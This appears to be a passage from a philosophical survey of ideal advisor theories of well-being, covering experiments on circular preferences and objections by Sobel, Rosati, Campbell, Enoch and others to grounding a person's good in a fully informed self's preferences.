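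*If P(x over y) ≥ ½ and P(y over z) ≥ ½, then P(x over z) ≥ ½.*

Here P(x over y) is the probability that the person chooses x when offered x and y. Six of the eight students violated this condition, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and by his test the violations were statistically significant for five of them. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

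The pattern was less common when Tversky changed the spacing of the gambles. He gave the preliminary test to 36 other students, and 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Six did when he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and eight did when he made the steps between the prizes smaller.

Tversky's explanation was that people ignore a small difference on the attribute that matters most to them and let another attribute decide. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. For example, an employer might hire the applicant with the higher IQ unless the scores are within three points of each other, and then hire the more experienced one. In Bar-Hillel and Margalit's version, the first applicant has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, the second has an IQ of 117 and three years, and the third has an IQ of 120 and no experience. The employer prefers the first to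 the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because their IQs differ by five points.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 students who seemed to follow such a rule and designed new applicants for each of them, based on how large a difference that student ignored. About 31% of their sets of three choices formed a cycle, compared with the 20% expected from the best-fitting consistent preferences combined with random variation.

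He suspected the same thing happens outside the laboratory. A car buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on the basic model agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price. By the end the car costs $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic model.

The employer and the car buyer both compare options one attribute at a time. Tversky described such comparisons with a general formula, on which a person prefers x to y if

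φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0.

Here x₁ and y₁ are the values the person puts on the two options' first attribute, and the function φ₁ determines how much a difference between them counts. If every φ is linear, so that twice the difference counts twice as much, the person's preferences are the same as if they had given each option a total score, and are therefore transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, transitivity is guaranteed only in this case. (With two attributes, the functions can be non-linear if they have the same shape.) May's rule is non-linear because any advantage counts the same, however large. Fred's attitude to money when he chooses his lunch is also non-linear, because $2 hardly matters to him but $4 does.

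Tversky doubted that his students were irrational. Comparing one attribute at a time is easier than scoring each option as a whole, and it usually gives a good approximation of what the person really prefers. He had chosen his gambles to exploit cases where the method fails. If this is right, idealisation should remove many such cycles, because an informed self with unlimited powers of thought doesn't need shortcuts. But a shortcut can only approximate a person's true preference if they have one. The car buyer might think for a week and still not know which accessories were worth the money.

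### Cycles that are not shortcuts

Bar-Hillel and Margalit classified the contexts in which people are likely to make circular choices, mainly by whether the value of an option depends on what the person gives up for it. It does not for May's marriage partners, Tversky's applicants or the candidates in an election. People could evaluate each of these options separately, and the cycle comes from a rule they use because it is convenient or, in an election, because it is fair.

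In other contexts the comparison is part of what the person cares about. A gambler who wins a fixed prize if his runner beats one other runner should care only about which of the two is more likely to win. A can be likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. The gambler will then rightly bet in a circle.

Regret can have a similar effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

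| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble gives an equal chance of $100, $200 or $300, so considered separately they are identical. But suppose someone also cares how their winnings compare with what they would have got from the other gamble. If two chances of being $100 ahead outweigh one chance of being $200 behind for them, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

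This person has made no mistake about the payoffs, so more information won't break the cycle. Their preferences no longer contradict each other if we describe the options more fully, such as "A when I could have had B", but that doesn't give an advisor a ranking of A, B and C themselves. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that people might do better to train themselves to be less swayed by regret. An informed self might well agree, but it would then be advising the person to change the preferences that produced the cycle.

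They also suggest that only choices may ever be circular, and that preferences, where people really have them, are not. They admit that this would be hard to establish, because they can only find out what someone prefers from what that person chooses. An ideal advisor theorist who relies on the suggestion has the same difficulty.

### Different orderings on different days

Tversky's students might also have changed their minds between one choice and the next. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most reports of circular preferences had failed to rule this out. In their example, a doctoral student lets his supervisor choose between two meeting places at a time. Out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times.

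She always chooses whichever place is nearer, and she teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and her preferences look circular only when her choices are totalled across the days. This is another case of Condorcet's paradox, with the days of the week as the voters.

Weak stochastic transitivity is therefore the wrong test for someone whose ranking varies. Regenwetter and colleagues used the triangle inequality instead:

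*P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.*

To see why this must hold, we can score a single transitive ranking 1 for each of the three preferences it contains and 0 for each it lacks. If it puts x above y and y above z, it must also put x above z, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it lacks either of the first two preferences, the sum is at most 1. Since the sum can't exceed 1 for any single ranking, it can't exceed 1 for a mixture of rankings either.

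The two conditions can come apart in both directions, as Regenwetter and colleagues show by giving Jim's friend Bob a supervisor as well:

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's supervisor | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | violated | 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, satisfied |
| Bob's supervisor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | satisfied | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, violated |

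Bob's supervisor looks the more sensible of the two, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce his choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues then reanalysed Tversky's gambles. The first of the eight students chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. That is over the limit of 1, but with only 20 choices for each pair it could easily happen by chance. Only one student violated the triangle inequalities significantly, even though Tversky had picked all eight because they seemed likely to have circular preferences. Iverson and Falmagne had already reported in 1985 that, with the correct statistics, only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Few researchers who cited Tversky afterwards mentioned this.

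For their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles within each of three sets, one of which was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation. Of the 54 sets of results, two violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. Suppose that half the time a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and the other half they have the reverse cycle. They choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, so the sum is only ½, even though their preferences are never transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might fit their results too, but they prefer the simpler explanation.

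Even if they are right, their explanation only partly helps ideal advisor theories. Jim's supervisor is easy to advise, because her ranking depends on where she is and she should meet Jim nearby. Someone who ranks the same three careers differently from week to week, while nothing else changes, is harder to advise, because each week's ranking is consistent but there is no single ranking for an advisor to improve.

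### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

After 2011, the best place to look for circular preferences was among options where a mixture of consistent rankings could not explain the results. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for such options with the help of a mathematical curiosity that Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959. One of their sets contained these lotteries:

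| Lottery | Three equally likely payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, and Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Z, but Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Someone who always chooses the option that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

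Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick ten sets of this kind and a control set of more ordinary lotteries. The students made every pairwise choice twice, with other tasks in between, and played one of their choices for real money. Their choices formed a cycle 26.5% of the time in the ten sets, compared with 6% in the control set. For the lotteries in the table, the figure was nearly 60%. Most cycles went the opposite way to the one that inspired the design, with students choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, so wanting the likelier winner was evidently not the main cause.

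The average of 26.5% is close to what random answers would produce. Students could not say that they had no preference, and a student who tossed a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible patterns, or 25% of the time. But coin-tossers would rarely give the same three answers twice. The students did so in 366 cases out of 1,000, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. The students who changed their answers least also had more cycles than the others, which is hard to explain if the cycles were errors.

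Changing rankings can't explain the results for the lotteries in the table either. If a student draws one of several consistent rankings afresh for each choice, the triangle inequality limits the chance of any particular cycle to 8/27, or about 30%. The chance of the same cycle occurring both times is then at most about 9%, but 26 of the 100 students repeated the same cycle. For most of the other sets, between 5% and 12% of students did so. Changing rankings might barely explain those results, but only if nearly every student was equally likely to draw each of the same three rankings.

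Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries together. Students chose Y, the sure £10, over Z in 35.5% of their pairwise choices but ranked it first of the three 48.5% of the time. Anyone who ranks Y first must rank it above Z, so no fixed mixture of consistent rankings could produce both figures. Adding X to the choice seems to have changed how the students compared Y with Z. If so, an advisor judging which of two options is better for someone would have to decide which other options to consider alongside them.

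Researchers still disagree about whether Tversky's own gambles produce circular preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported him and more recent work cast doubt on the evidence. They reviewed six replications using a model that can predict either transitive or circular preferences, depending on how a person weighs differences. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, later compared explanations in which a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another with explanations in which it cannot.

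Stable cycles seem to be rare with ordinary gambles. In the control set, only one of Butler and Pogrebna's 100 students gave the same circular answers twice, and Regenwetter and colleagues found no more significant violations in their own experiment than chance alone would produce. Cycles can be fairly common with options designed to produce them, as the 26 students show, even though they otherwise ranked lotteries consistently much of the time. Careers and marriages differ in many more ways than lotteries do, which gives cycles more room to arise, but experimenters can't test this by having someone choose between the same two careers 20 times.

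## The objection that no advisor can know every life, 1988 to 2012

Butler and Pogrebna needed only three numbers to tell their students everything relevant about a lottery. But an advisor comparing careers or marriages needs to know what it would be like to live each one. Between 1988 and 1995, several philosophers argued that nobody could know this about every life open to a person. If they were right, nobody could be such an advisor, and the question of whether the advisor's preferences were consistent would not arise.

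### The same facts in words, pictures and models

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, criticised Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person dwells vividly and repeatedly on the relevant facts. He objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that desires respond differently to each. Suppose someone is considering buying a house that hasn't been built yet. They can read a description, look at drawings or look at a scale model, and all three may give the same information about the rooms. The model might still make them want the house when the description did not. Brandt would have to say which presentation brings out the rational desire, and Velleman thought that none has a special claim to.

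Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't solve the problem, because the model conveys the shape of the rooms more vividly, but a good description may better convey what it is like to live in them in January. The buyer could study all three, but only in some order, and that order might affect what the buyer wants.

*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) quotes another of Velleman's arguments. No real person could know everything without great changes to their psychology, and there may be many different ways to make those changes. For example, we might enlarge their memory or make them less easily bored. If the resulting people would want different things, there is no single answer to what the person would want if they knew everything. Railton had hoped that a long series of small changes would lead to the same A+ whatever their order, and Velleman's argument gives a reason to doubt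 this.

Dwelling on vivid detail can also distort a person's preferences, as Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). If a guest at a dinner party pictured exactly what was going on in everyone's stomach, they might want to go home, although staying would be good for them. Sidgwick had asked for vividness because the champagne drinker's thought of the hangover was too faint. The guest's thought of digestion is also faint, but the guest is better off that way. The hangover seems to matter to the drinker's good, and the digestion doesn't seem to matter to the guest's, but an ideal advisor theorist can't assume this, because the theory was supposed to tell us what matters to a person's good.

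Loeb opened *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* with changes of desire that seem to be improvements. A thirsty man no longer wants the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher stops dreaming of becoming a lifeguard on learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Information causes the change in each case, so one might conclude that a desire is better whenever information caused it.

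Loeb thought this didn't follow, and the dinner guest shows why. True information about digestion causes the guest's new desire, just as true information about poison causes the thirsty man's. The thirsty man's case convinces us because we can see what he had got wrong, but the guest hadn't got anything wrong. Brandt can't dismiss digestion as irrelevant, because he counted information as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. Loeb also worried that repeating the facts might make someone bored, bitter or indifferent, so that a desire that survived ten repetitions might not survive a thousand.

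Brandt tried to keep the test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeating the facts to oneself would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that what *would* happen in therapy is still hypothetical, so the word "actually" adds nothing. This seems hasty, because what a drug would do is also hypothetical, and we find out by giving someone the drug. But nobody can test the effect of knowing every fact about every life, so Brandt's realism helps only with modest amounts of information.

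### Living the lives one after another

An advisor who actually lived each life would not need to choose between a description and a scale model. In 1994 Sobel considered whether this could work. He was interested in a common kind of moral theory that first decides how good each life is for the person living it, and then combines the results in some morally acceptable way. Critics had concentrated on how to combine the results. Sobel thought the first step at least as doubtful, and his argument against it goes roughly like this:

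1. To say how good each of a person's possible lives would be for them, an advisor must be able to judge all of those lives accurately.
2. Only someone who has lived certain lives can judge them accurately.
3. Living one life can leave someone unable to experience another as the actual person would, and so unable to judge it.
4. The advisor must therefore either live the lives in series, remembering each one, or forget each life before starting the next.
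5. An advisor who remembers the earlier lives can't experience the later ones accurately.
6. An advisor who forgets them has to recover the memories in order to compare the lives, and recovering the memory of a life is not the same as living it.
7. So no advisor can judge all the lives accurately.

Campbell gives an example of a problem with the serial model. Suppose a person would be alive in 1963 in all of their possible lives, and would hear of President Kennedy's assassination in many of them. An advisor who lived these lives one after another would be shocked only the first time. In every later life the advisor would already know the news, and so wouldn't experience that life as the actual person would.

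Sometimes a whole life depends on not knowing about other lives. A woman who grows up in a closed religious community may be content partly because she has no idea what else she could have done. An advisor who has already been a surgeon and a jazz singer can't find out what her life is like. Putting her life first in the series would help, but other lives may depend on ignorance too and only one can come first, so Premise 5 looks secure.

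In the amnesia model, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. Campbell compares this to dreaming. A dreamer takes each dream for reality while it lasts, but on waking can recall several dreams and tell them apart from waking life.

A more drastic reply to premise 1 is to let the advisor know less. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, noted that Sobel and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, were attacking theories that require full information. A theory with a more modest requirement might avoid their objections. Murphy instead defended a theory with no idealisation at all, on which a person's good consists in getting what they actually desire. (Such a theory can perhaps deal with the glass of bleach, since the person wants water and drinking bleach doesn't satisfy that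 desire.) Norlin, who reviewed Rosati's article, also thought that a theory with a modest requirement would avoid her arguments. "Full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, and he suspected that Rosati might accept that version. She wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

If the advisor has to know only what the person is capable of finding out, the advisor is possible, but we again have to choose between advisors. Someone may be capable of finding out what it is like to spend their thirties on a farm or in a law firm, but they can't do both. The version of them who knows the farm and the version who knows the law firm are equally well informed, and they may disagree. Brandt limited the information to the science of the person's day, but Loeb thought that this would make a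 person's good implausibly relative. A feverish patient in 1700 who had learned all the medicine of his time might still have wanted a doctor to bleed him, and it would be odd to conclude that bleeding was good for him.

### Whether judging a life requires living it

Rosati begins with people who have to choose between a secular life and a religious one, or between the arts and business. Whichever they choose, they will come to value some of the things that go with it. It is natural to think that they can't judge such a life properly from outside, which is premise 2.

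Anton Tupa denied this in his 2006 doctoral thesis. He thought that an advisor could assess a life using propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case), without adopting the point of view of the person living it. He also doubted that knowing what something is like could amount to evaluating it. And he complained that Sobel demanded more accuracy from the advisor than we get from our most reliable everyday judgements.

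A doctor who has never had a migraine is a good example in Tupa's favour. She doesn't know what a migraine is like, but she knows it is awful because her patients tell her so and go to great lengths to avoid another. But she relies on patients who have had days with a migraine and days without, and nobody has spent the same thirty years as both a monk and a banker. The advisor can learn from each of these possible selves how content he is with his own life, judged by the standards that life has given him, but neither can tell it how the two lives compare.

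These reports may also conflict when nobody has made a mistake. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines that you are considering getting married, and know that you will prefer being unmarried if you marry and being married if you don't. If we accept the verdict from inside each life, each life is better for you than the other, which is a preference cycle with two members. Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about judging a single life, since we can learn from reports that a life is miserable. It is more plausible as a claim about comparing two lives that would each give the person different standards.

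### The advisor who forgets

Sobel raised four objections to consulting an informed self, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 later asked whether they also apply to an AI that tries to extrapolate what one person would want. One objection, which Sobel called the problem of too many voices, arises before the advisor has lived any lives. Campbell's example is Susan, who is fifty. We could idealise Susan as she is now, or as she was at twenty or even at five, and these informed selves might disagree. Perhaps the best judge would be Susan at the end of her life, when she has the most experience. But she has many possible futures, each with a different old Susan, and somebody would have to decide between their views.

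The other three objections concern an advisor who has lived all the lives and recovered its memories. Sobel pointed out that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it. A man of forty can remember being in love at sixteen, including the sleepless nights and the letters, but may no longer see why it mattered so much. An advisor who recalls a religious life after many secular ones may likewise remember the prayers but find them naive. It would then judge the life from a point of view that the person living it never had.

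Campbell tries to answer this problem by improving the advisor's memory. His advisor recalls how each moment felt at the time, regardless of how anyone judged it later, and can relive a life if the memory of it starts to fade. This seems a fair answer about feelings. With a good enough memory, the man of forty could recall exactly how happy he was at sixteen. But he would still have to decide, as a man of forty, how much that kind of happiness was worth.

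Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the advisor mad. A person of thirty who will face twenty yes-or-no decisions has over a million possible futures (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If each lasts fifty years, the advisor would have to remember more than 52 million years. Defining an ideal advisor as sane, with whatever memory the job needs, avoids the madness, but a mind that can calmly hold that many memories has little in common with the person it is advising. It is also unclear which of the many possible minds like that is the right one, which is the difficulty Velleman raised about knowing everything.

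Finally, an advisor used to perfect knowledge and reasoning might decide that its limited actual self would be better off dead. People sometimes say they would rather die than suffer a severe brain injury, because they compare life after the injury with the life they have now. The advisor would be making the same comparison, but its actual self has never had the advisor's abilities and so has not lost them. Railton's formula doesn't prevent this, because it asks what the advisor would want if it were to find itself in the actual person's condition, and the advisor might want to die rather than end up there.

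An advisor on the amnesia model at least remembers the limited life from the inside, where being limited didn't feel like a loss. An advisor who recalls this accurately has little reason to think its actual self would be better off dead. If the advisor can't recall it accurately, the problem is its memory, and this objection adds little to the one about recalling a life.

### Scoring lives in pairs

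Campbell's main reply to these objections is to ask the advisor an easier question. His advisor says how satisfying each life feels, on the whole, to the person living it, rather than which life the advisor prefers. Campbell calls this phenomenal well-being and doesn't claim that it is the whole of a person's good. Someone's most satisfying life might be a serial killer's, and Campbell hopes that most of us, if idealised, would not want such a life for our actual selves.

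Campbell starts with the example of choosing a favourite ice cream. Most people think they can taste thirty-one flavours and say which they like best, but their mood, how full they are and the order of the samples all affect the result. If Mary could relive each tasting exactly as it happened, as often as she liked, she could compare the tastings two at a time without these distortions. Campbell thinks that anyone else who relived Mary's tastings would rank them in much the same way, since her enjoyment is already part of the experience. If this also holds for lives, it no longer matters which Susan we idealise, because all of the informed selves will agree.

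Even a very good judge will find some lives too close to call, and these judgements need not be transitive. The advisor might be unable to separate X from Y or Y from Z, and yet be sure that X is more satisfying than Z. Campbell therefore gives a life two points for each comparison it wins, one for each tie and none for each loss:

| Life | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
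| X | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The scores rank X above Y and Y above Z. This is a sensible way to use the one clear verdict, provided there is a true order of satisfaction for the scores to approximate.

The scores are less helpful with a real cycle. If the advisor prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each life wins once and loses once, so they all get two points. The result is a three-way tie, even though the advisor isn't indifferent between any two of the lives. Suppose we add a fourth life, W, which loses to X and ties with Y and Z. X now has four points, Y and Z have three each, and W has two. Adding W puts X above Z, although the advisor still prefers Z to X.

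Campbell would say that such a cycle can't arise, since he assumes that every experience has a place on a single scale of satisfaction. He defends this against the claim that some experiences can't be compared, such as eating a good Thai meal and playing catch with one's son. He argues that if we add a hair to the food, then a huffy waiter, then too much spice, the game will eventually be clearly more satisfying. But this shows only that the game is better than a bad Thai meal, not that the game and the good meal were nearly equal. If they had been, we might have expected the hair alone to make the game clearly more satisfying.

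Campbell concedes in a footnote that if there is no fact about how satisfying lives are, his account faces the problem of too many voices, and that he knows of no adequate solution to it. An ideal advisor theorist who thinks that preferences ground value already faces this problem, because on that view there is no fact about which life is better until the advisor prefers one. Campbell has an answer to Sobel about satisfaction because his advisor only measures how satisfying lives are, but that answer doesn't extend to preferences that are supposed to determine which life is better.

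### An advisor with no character of its own

Rosati thought that even the idea of an advisor who fully appreciates every life is incoherent. Norlin explains her argument by comparing two choices. Someone deciding between licorice and peach ice cream has the same tastes whichever they try. But a person who could become either sympathetic to others or stubbornly obtuse has to decide whether to develop certain sensibilities or to stifle them. The argument then goes as follows:

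1. To appreciate a life fully, one must be a certain sort of person.
2. Different lives call for incompatible sorts of person.
3. An advisor who can fully appreciate all of them must therefore be able to become any of these people.
4. But to prefer one life to another, the advisor needs a character of its own to choose from, and an advisor like this has none.

An advisor who adopted the perspective of every life would have no stable perspective of its own from which to rank those lives. Rosati also argued that even if such an advisor existed, its preferences would lack authority for the actual person.

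Giving the advisor a fixed character leads to the opposite problem, which Campbell adapts from Rosati. An obtuse advisor can live a sympathetic life from the inside, but it is obtuse again when it wakes up and has to compare the lives. Campbell thinks living so many lives would gradually make the advisor less obtuse. Perhaps it would, but then the advisor would be comparing the lives as the sympathetic person it had become, and its preference for the sympathetic life would be little evidence of what suits an obtuse person.

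Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate at the same moment a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. He replies that people can compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully appreciate both at once. This reply works if the advisor only has to compare how much delight there was. If the advisor has to say which life it wants, it needs some attitude to cruelty. Campbell allows that the need for a character on which to base its choices is more pressing on an account like Railton's, where the advisor's reactions determine what is good.

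Norlin doubted that Rosati had shown such an advisor to be impossible, as opposed to very hard to imagine. Premise 4 is also open to question, since an advisor could understand many characters without losing its own, just as a good novelist can write a convincing miser and remain generous. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replied to another of Rosati's claims, that the full-information account can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. He treated a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. If he was right, an advisor could start from the ideals the person already has and use its knowledge of other lives to apply them.

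The novelist doesn't appreciate miserliness quite as a miser does, though, so this advisor would lack the full appreciation that Rosati was attacking. That seems a minor loss for the theory, since a person can reasonably decide against becoming a miser without first learning to love money for its own sake. But an advisor who judges every life by the ideals Susan has at fifty may advise differently from one who uses the ideals she had at twenty, so Rosati's argument leaves us with the problem of too many voices.

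### Lives that have no ranking

Sobel assumes in premise 1 that the advisor must be able to judge all of a person's possible lives, which is a lot to ask of any theory. We don't expect a definition of baldness to classify every head as bald or not bald, and we would distrust one that did. Likewise, a theory of personal good might rank some lives as better for Susan than others and leave certain pairs unranked. Premises 3 and 5 can then be true without seriously weakening the theory. The advisor may be unable to compare the convent with the jazz club but can still say that both are better for Susan than a life of constant pain.

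This also suggests a way to handle the many voices:

*One life is better for a person than another if all of their informed selves prefer it.*

If the informed selves disagree about two lives, neither life is better. Unlike a majority vote, this rule can't produce a cycle as long as each informed self's ranking is transitive. If they all prefer x to y and y to z, then they all prefer x to z, so x is better than z.

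Requiring unanimity allows one eccentric to block any comparison. If a single possible Susan would develop a taste for constant pain, it is no longer true that the convent is better for Susan. We would have to exclude that possible Susan, but we can't do so merely because her taste is bad for her, since we are still trying to find out what is good for Susan.

Gaps can also leave someone worse off after a series of choices. Suppose Susan's informed selves all prefer a warm convent to a slightly colder one, but disagree about how each compares with life as a jazz singer. Susan could leave the warm convent to sing, and then give up singing for the cold convent. Neither move takes her to a life worse than the one she is leaving, but she ends up worse off than she began. An advisor would have to remember where she started in order to warn her.

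Sobel's premise that the advisor must judge every life is the easiest to give up, and without it he has not shown that full-information accounts are unworkable. His argument against the serial model succeeds. His argument against the amnesia model is convincing about preferences but less convincing about feelings, which a good enough memory might preserve. This leaves an advisor that can reject many lives but has no single view about many others.

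Unanimity also doesn't guarantee a consistent answer if the informed selves have inconsistent preferences. If every informed version of Fred keeps his circular preferences about lunch, they all agree, and the rule gives a circular ranking of which lunches are better for him.

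## Why an ideal self's preferences should count, 1995 to 2025

Suppose Susan's informed self has surveyed all her possible lives, ranks them without cycles, and puts the convent first. Susan, who is happy singing jazz, can still ask why she should care what this other person prefers. Since 1995, some philosophers have doubted that an informed self has any authority over the actual one. Others have asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first.

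### Advice that leaves a person cold

Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Her requirement, as Shemmer quotes it, was that learning you would want something under the theory's ideal conditions should matter to you somewhat, even if the thing itself still doesn't. She did not require you to want it already, since Lonnie can benefit from clear fluids he has no desire to drink.

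Rosati thought full-information accounts fail this test because an advisor may need feelings that the actual person lacks. In his review of Rosati, Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her advisor must empathise with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and may then want her to be more tactful. But if she has no empathy herself, the wishes of an empathetic advisor may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order black bottom pie.

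Whether she has a reason to listen depends on why the advisor wants her to be tactful. If she is about to lose friends whose company she enjoys, the advisor can tell her so, and she has a reason to listen even without empathy. If the advisor only wants to avoid the pain of seeing the friends hurt, she can fairly answer that the feeling is the advisor's and not hers. The objection is therefore stronger against an advisor who has acquired new concerns than against one who has learned new facts relevant to the concerns she already has. Norlin said it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. A survey wouldn't fully settle it, though, because people also ignore good advice out of pride.

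Rosati also raised the objection that the informed self is not the same person, but did not rely much on it. She allowed that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a better informed view. But she worried that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that they might acquire repugnant traits. For example, an advisor who had to learn exactly what cruelty feels like might become callous.

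Beaulieu defended the full-information account on both points. He seems right to count ideals among a person's motives, which means that a coward's advisor can work with the coward's wish to be brave. He also argued that the changes involved in becoming informed are beneficial, but he needs to say what makes them beneficial. If he means that they are good for the person, he is relying on the notion that the account was supposed to explain. If he means that they make the person's beliefs more accurate, then the callous advisor has benefited too.

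### Adjusting the advice

Even a trusted advisor needs a way to get from what it wants for itself to what it should want for someone else. Railton's formula appeals to what A+ would want A to want, and Shemmer argued that this wording hides the need for a standard. Suppose an advisor who has developed a fine palate wants an expensive wine for itself but not for its actual self, who would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. The advisor seems to follow the rule of wanting for the actual self whatever it wants for itself, except the things the actual self won't enjoy. Shemmer rejected this rule because it relies on pleasure, which he thought a desire theory was meant to explain. The rule is therefore circular in the same way as making the advisor benevolent by definition.

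Shemmer asked which desires an advisor could reasonably want someone to have. His example is a man about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. If the advisor simply wants him to stop wanting the drink, it wants an inexplicable change of mind, since he still believes the glass contains gin. If the advisor imagines him with all of its own information, he becomes a copy of the advisor, and what suits him no longer differs from what suits the advisor. Shemmer concluded that the advisor should want him to have only those desires that it would be rational for him to adopt on learning that the advisor wanted him to have them. The advisor can therefore want him to desire not to drink the lemonade, because someone could show him evidence about what is in the glass.

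New tastes are harder to justify. Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and their advisor has tried vanilla and thinks it wonderful. Shemmer held that the advisor's delight gives this person no reason to want vanilla unless vanilla serves some aim they already have. He also described going to a Bond film in the mood for action. The film is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish he had seen something more subtle, and his advisor knows that a drama would have been much better. No information he could have checked beforehand would have justified the switch, so on Shemmer's reading the advisor could not reasonably have wanted him to want the drama. Yet most of us think the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer said we must give up either the theory or our intuitions about such cases.

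It may be enough to relax his demand for justification. Someone who has shared a man's taste in films for twenty years can give him a good reason to skip the Bond film without proving anything about what it is like to watch the drama. The man's informed self should be at least as reliable. Shemmer would object that this assumes a desire for enjoyment, but most people who go to the cinema have that desire. We can also recognise enjoyment without having a theory of what is good for a person.

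### Why anyone improves a watch

"Why Idealize?" (David Enoch, 2005) raised the more basic challenge, which it illustrated with a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the watch can show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a stopped watch would be as accurate as any other. Enoch argued that the same goes for desires. Information can help a person's desires track a good that exists independently of them, but if desires ground the person's good, an uninformed desire cannot be mistaken about it.

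Anyone who holds the grounding view therefore faces a dilemma. They could let actual desires count, which fits the idea behind the view but gives hopeless answers in many cases. Or they could let only idealised desires count, which gives better answers but, according to Enoch, for no reason that they are entitled to. Sobel set out the four reasons that Enoch considered on their behalf:

1. Idealising makes desires more accurate, as charging the battery makes a watch more accurate. This presupposes something independent for them to be accurate about.
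2. Idealised desires match our judgements about what is good for people. Enoch granted this for the sake of argument, but he replied that many possible theories could match the same judgements, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
3. People already deliberate in this way. When they are unsure about an option, they try to imagine it more fully and put more trust in the desires that result. Enoch answered that people who do this take themselves to be finding out about a value that is there anyway. Even if they are mistaken, that belief best explains the practice.
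4. Ordinary thought about value may be partly confused, and idealised desires may be a good replacement for what people have in mind. Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't damage a revisionary theory of this kind.

Sobel thought the concession greatly weakened the objection, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton had all offered their theories as revisionary. But a revisionary theorist still has to say why we should adopt this replacement and not another. If two ways of idealising Susan recommend different lives, her confusion about the word "good" gives us no reason to prefer one way over the other.

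### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel also had his own reason for idealising, which he thought most people in the debate had taken for granted. The woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, so in a sense she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Sobel argued that only desires formed with an accurate understanding of an option respond to the option as it is. On this view, the advisor has an independent fact to track, which is what the option would be like, but that fact is not itself about value.

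The philosopher Arthur Ripstein had claimed that nobody can choose between idealisations without judging their results by an independent standard. Sobel's ice cream test is a good reply. The tasting can be double-blind, so even the test's designer cannot steer it towards a favourite, and we can see why a clean palate helps without knowing which flavour should win. Sobel also doubted that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, which would make full information a poor way to secure particular answers.

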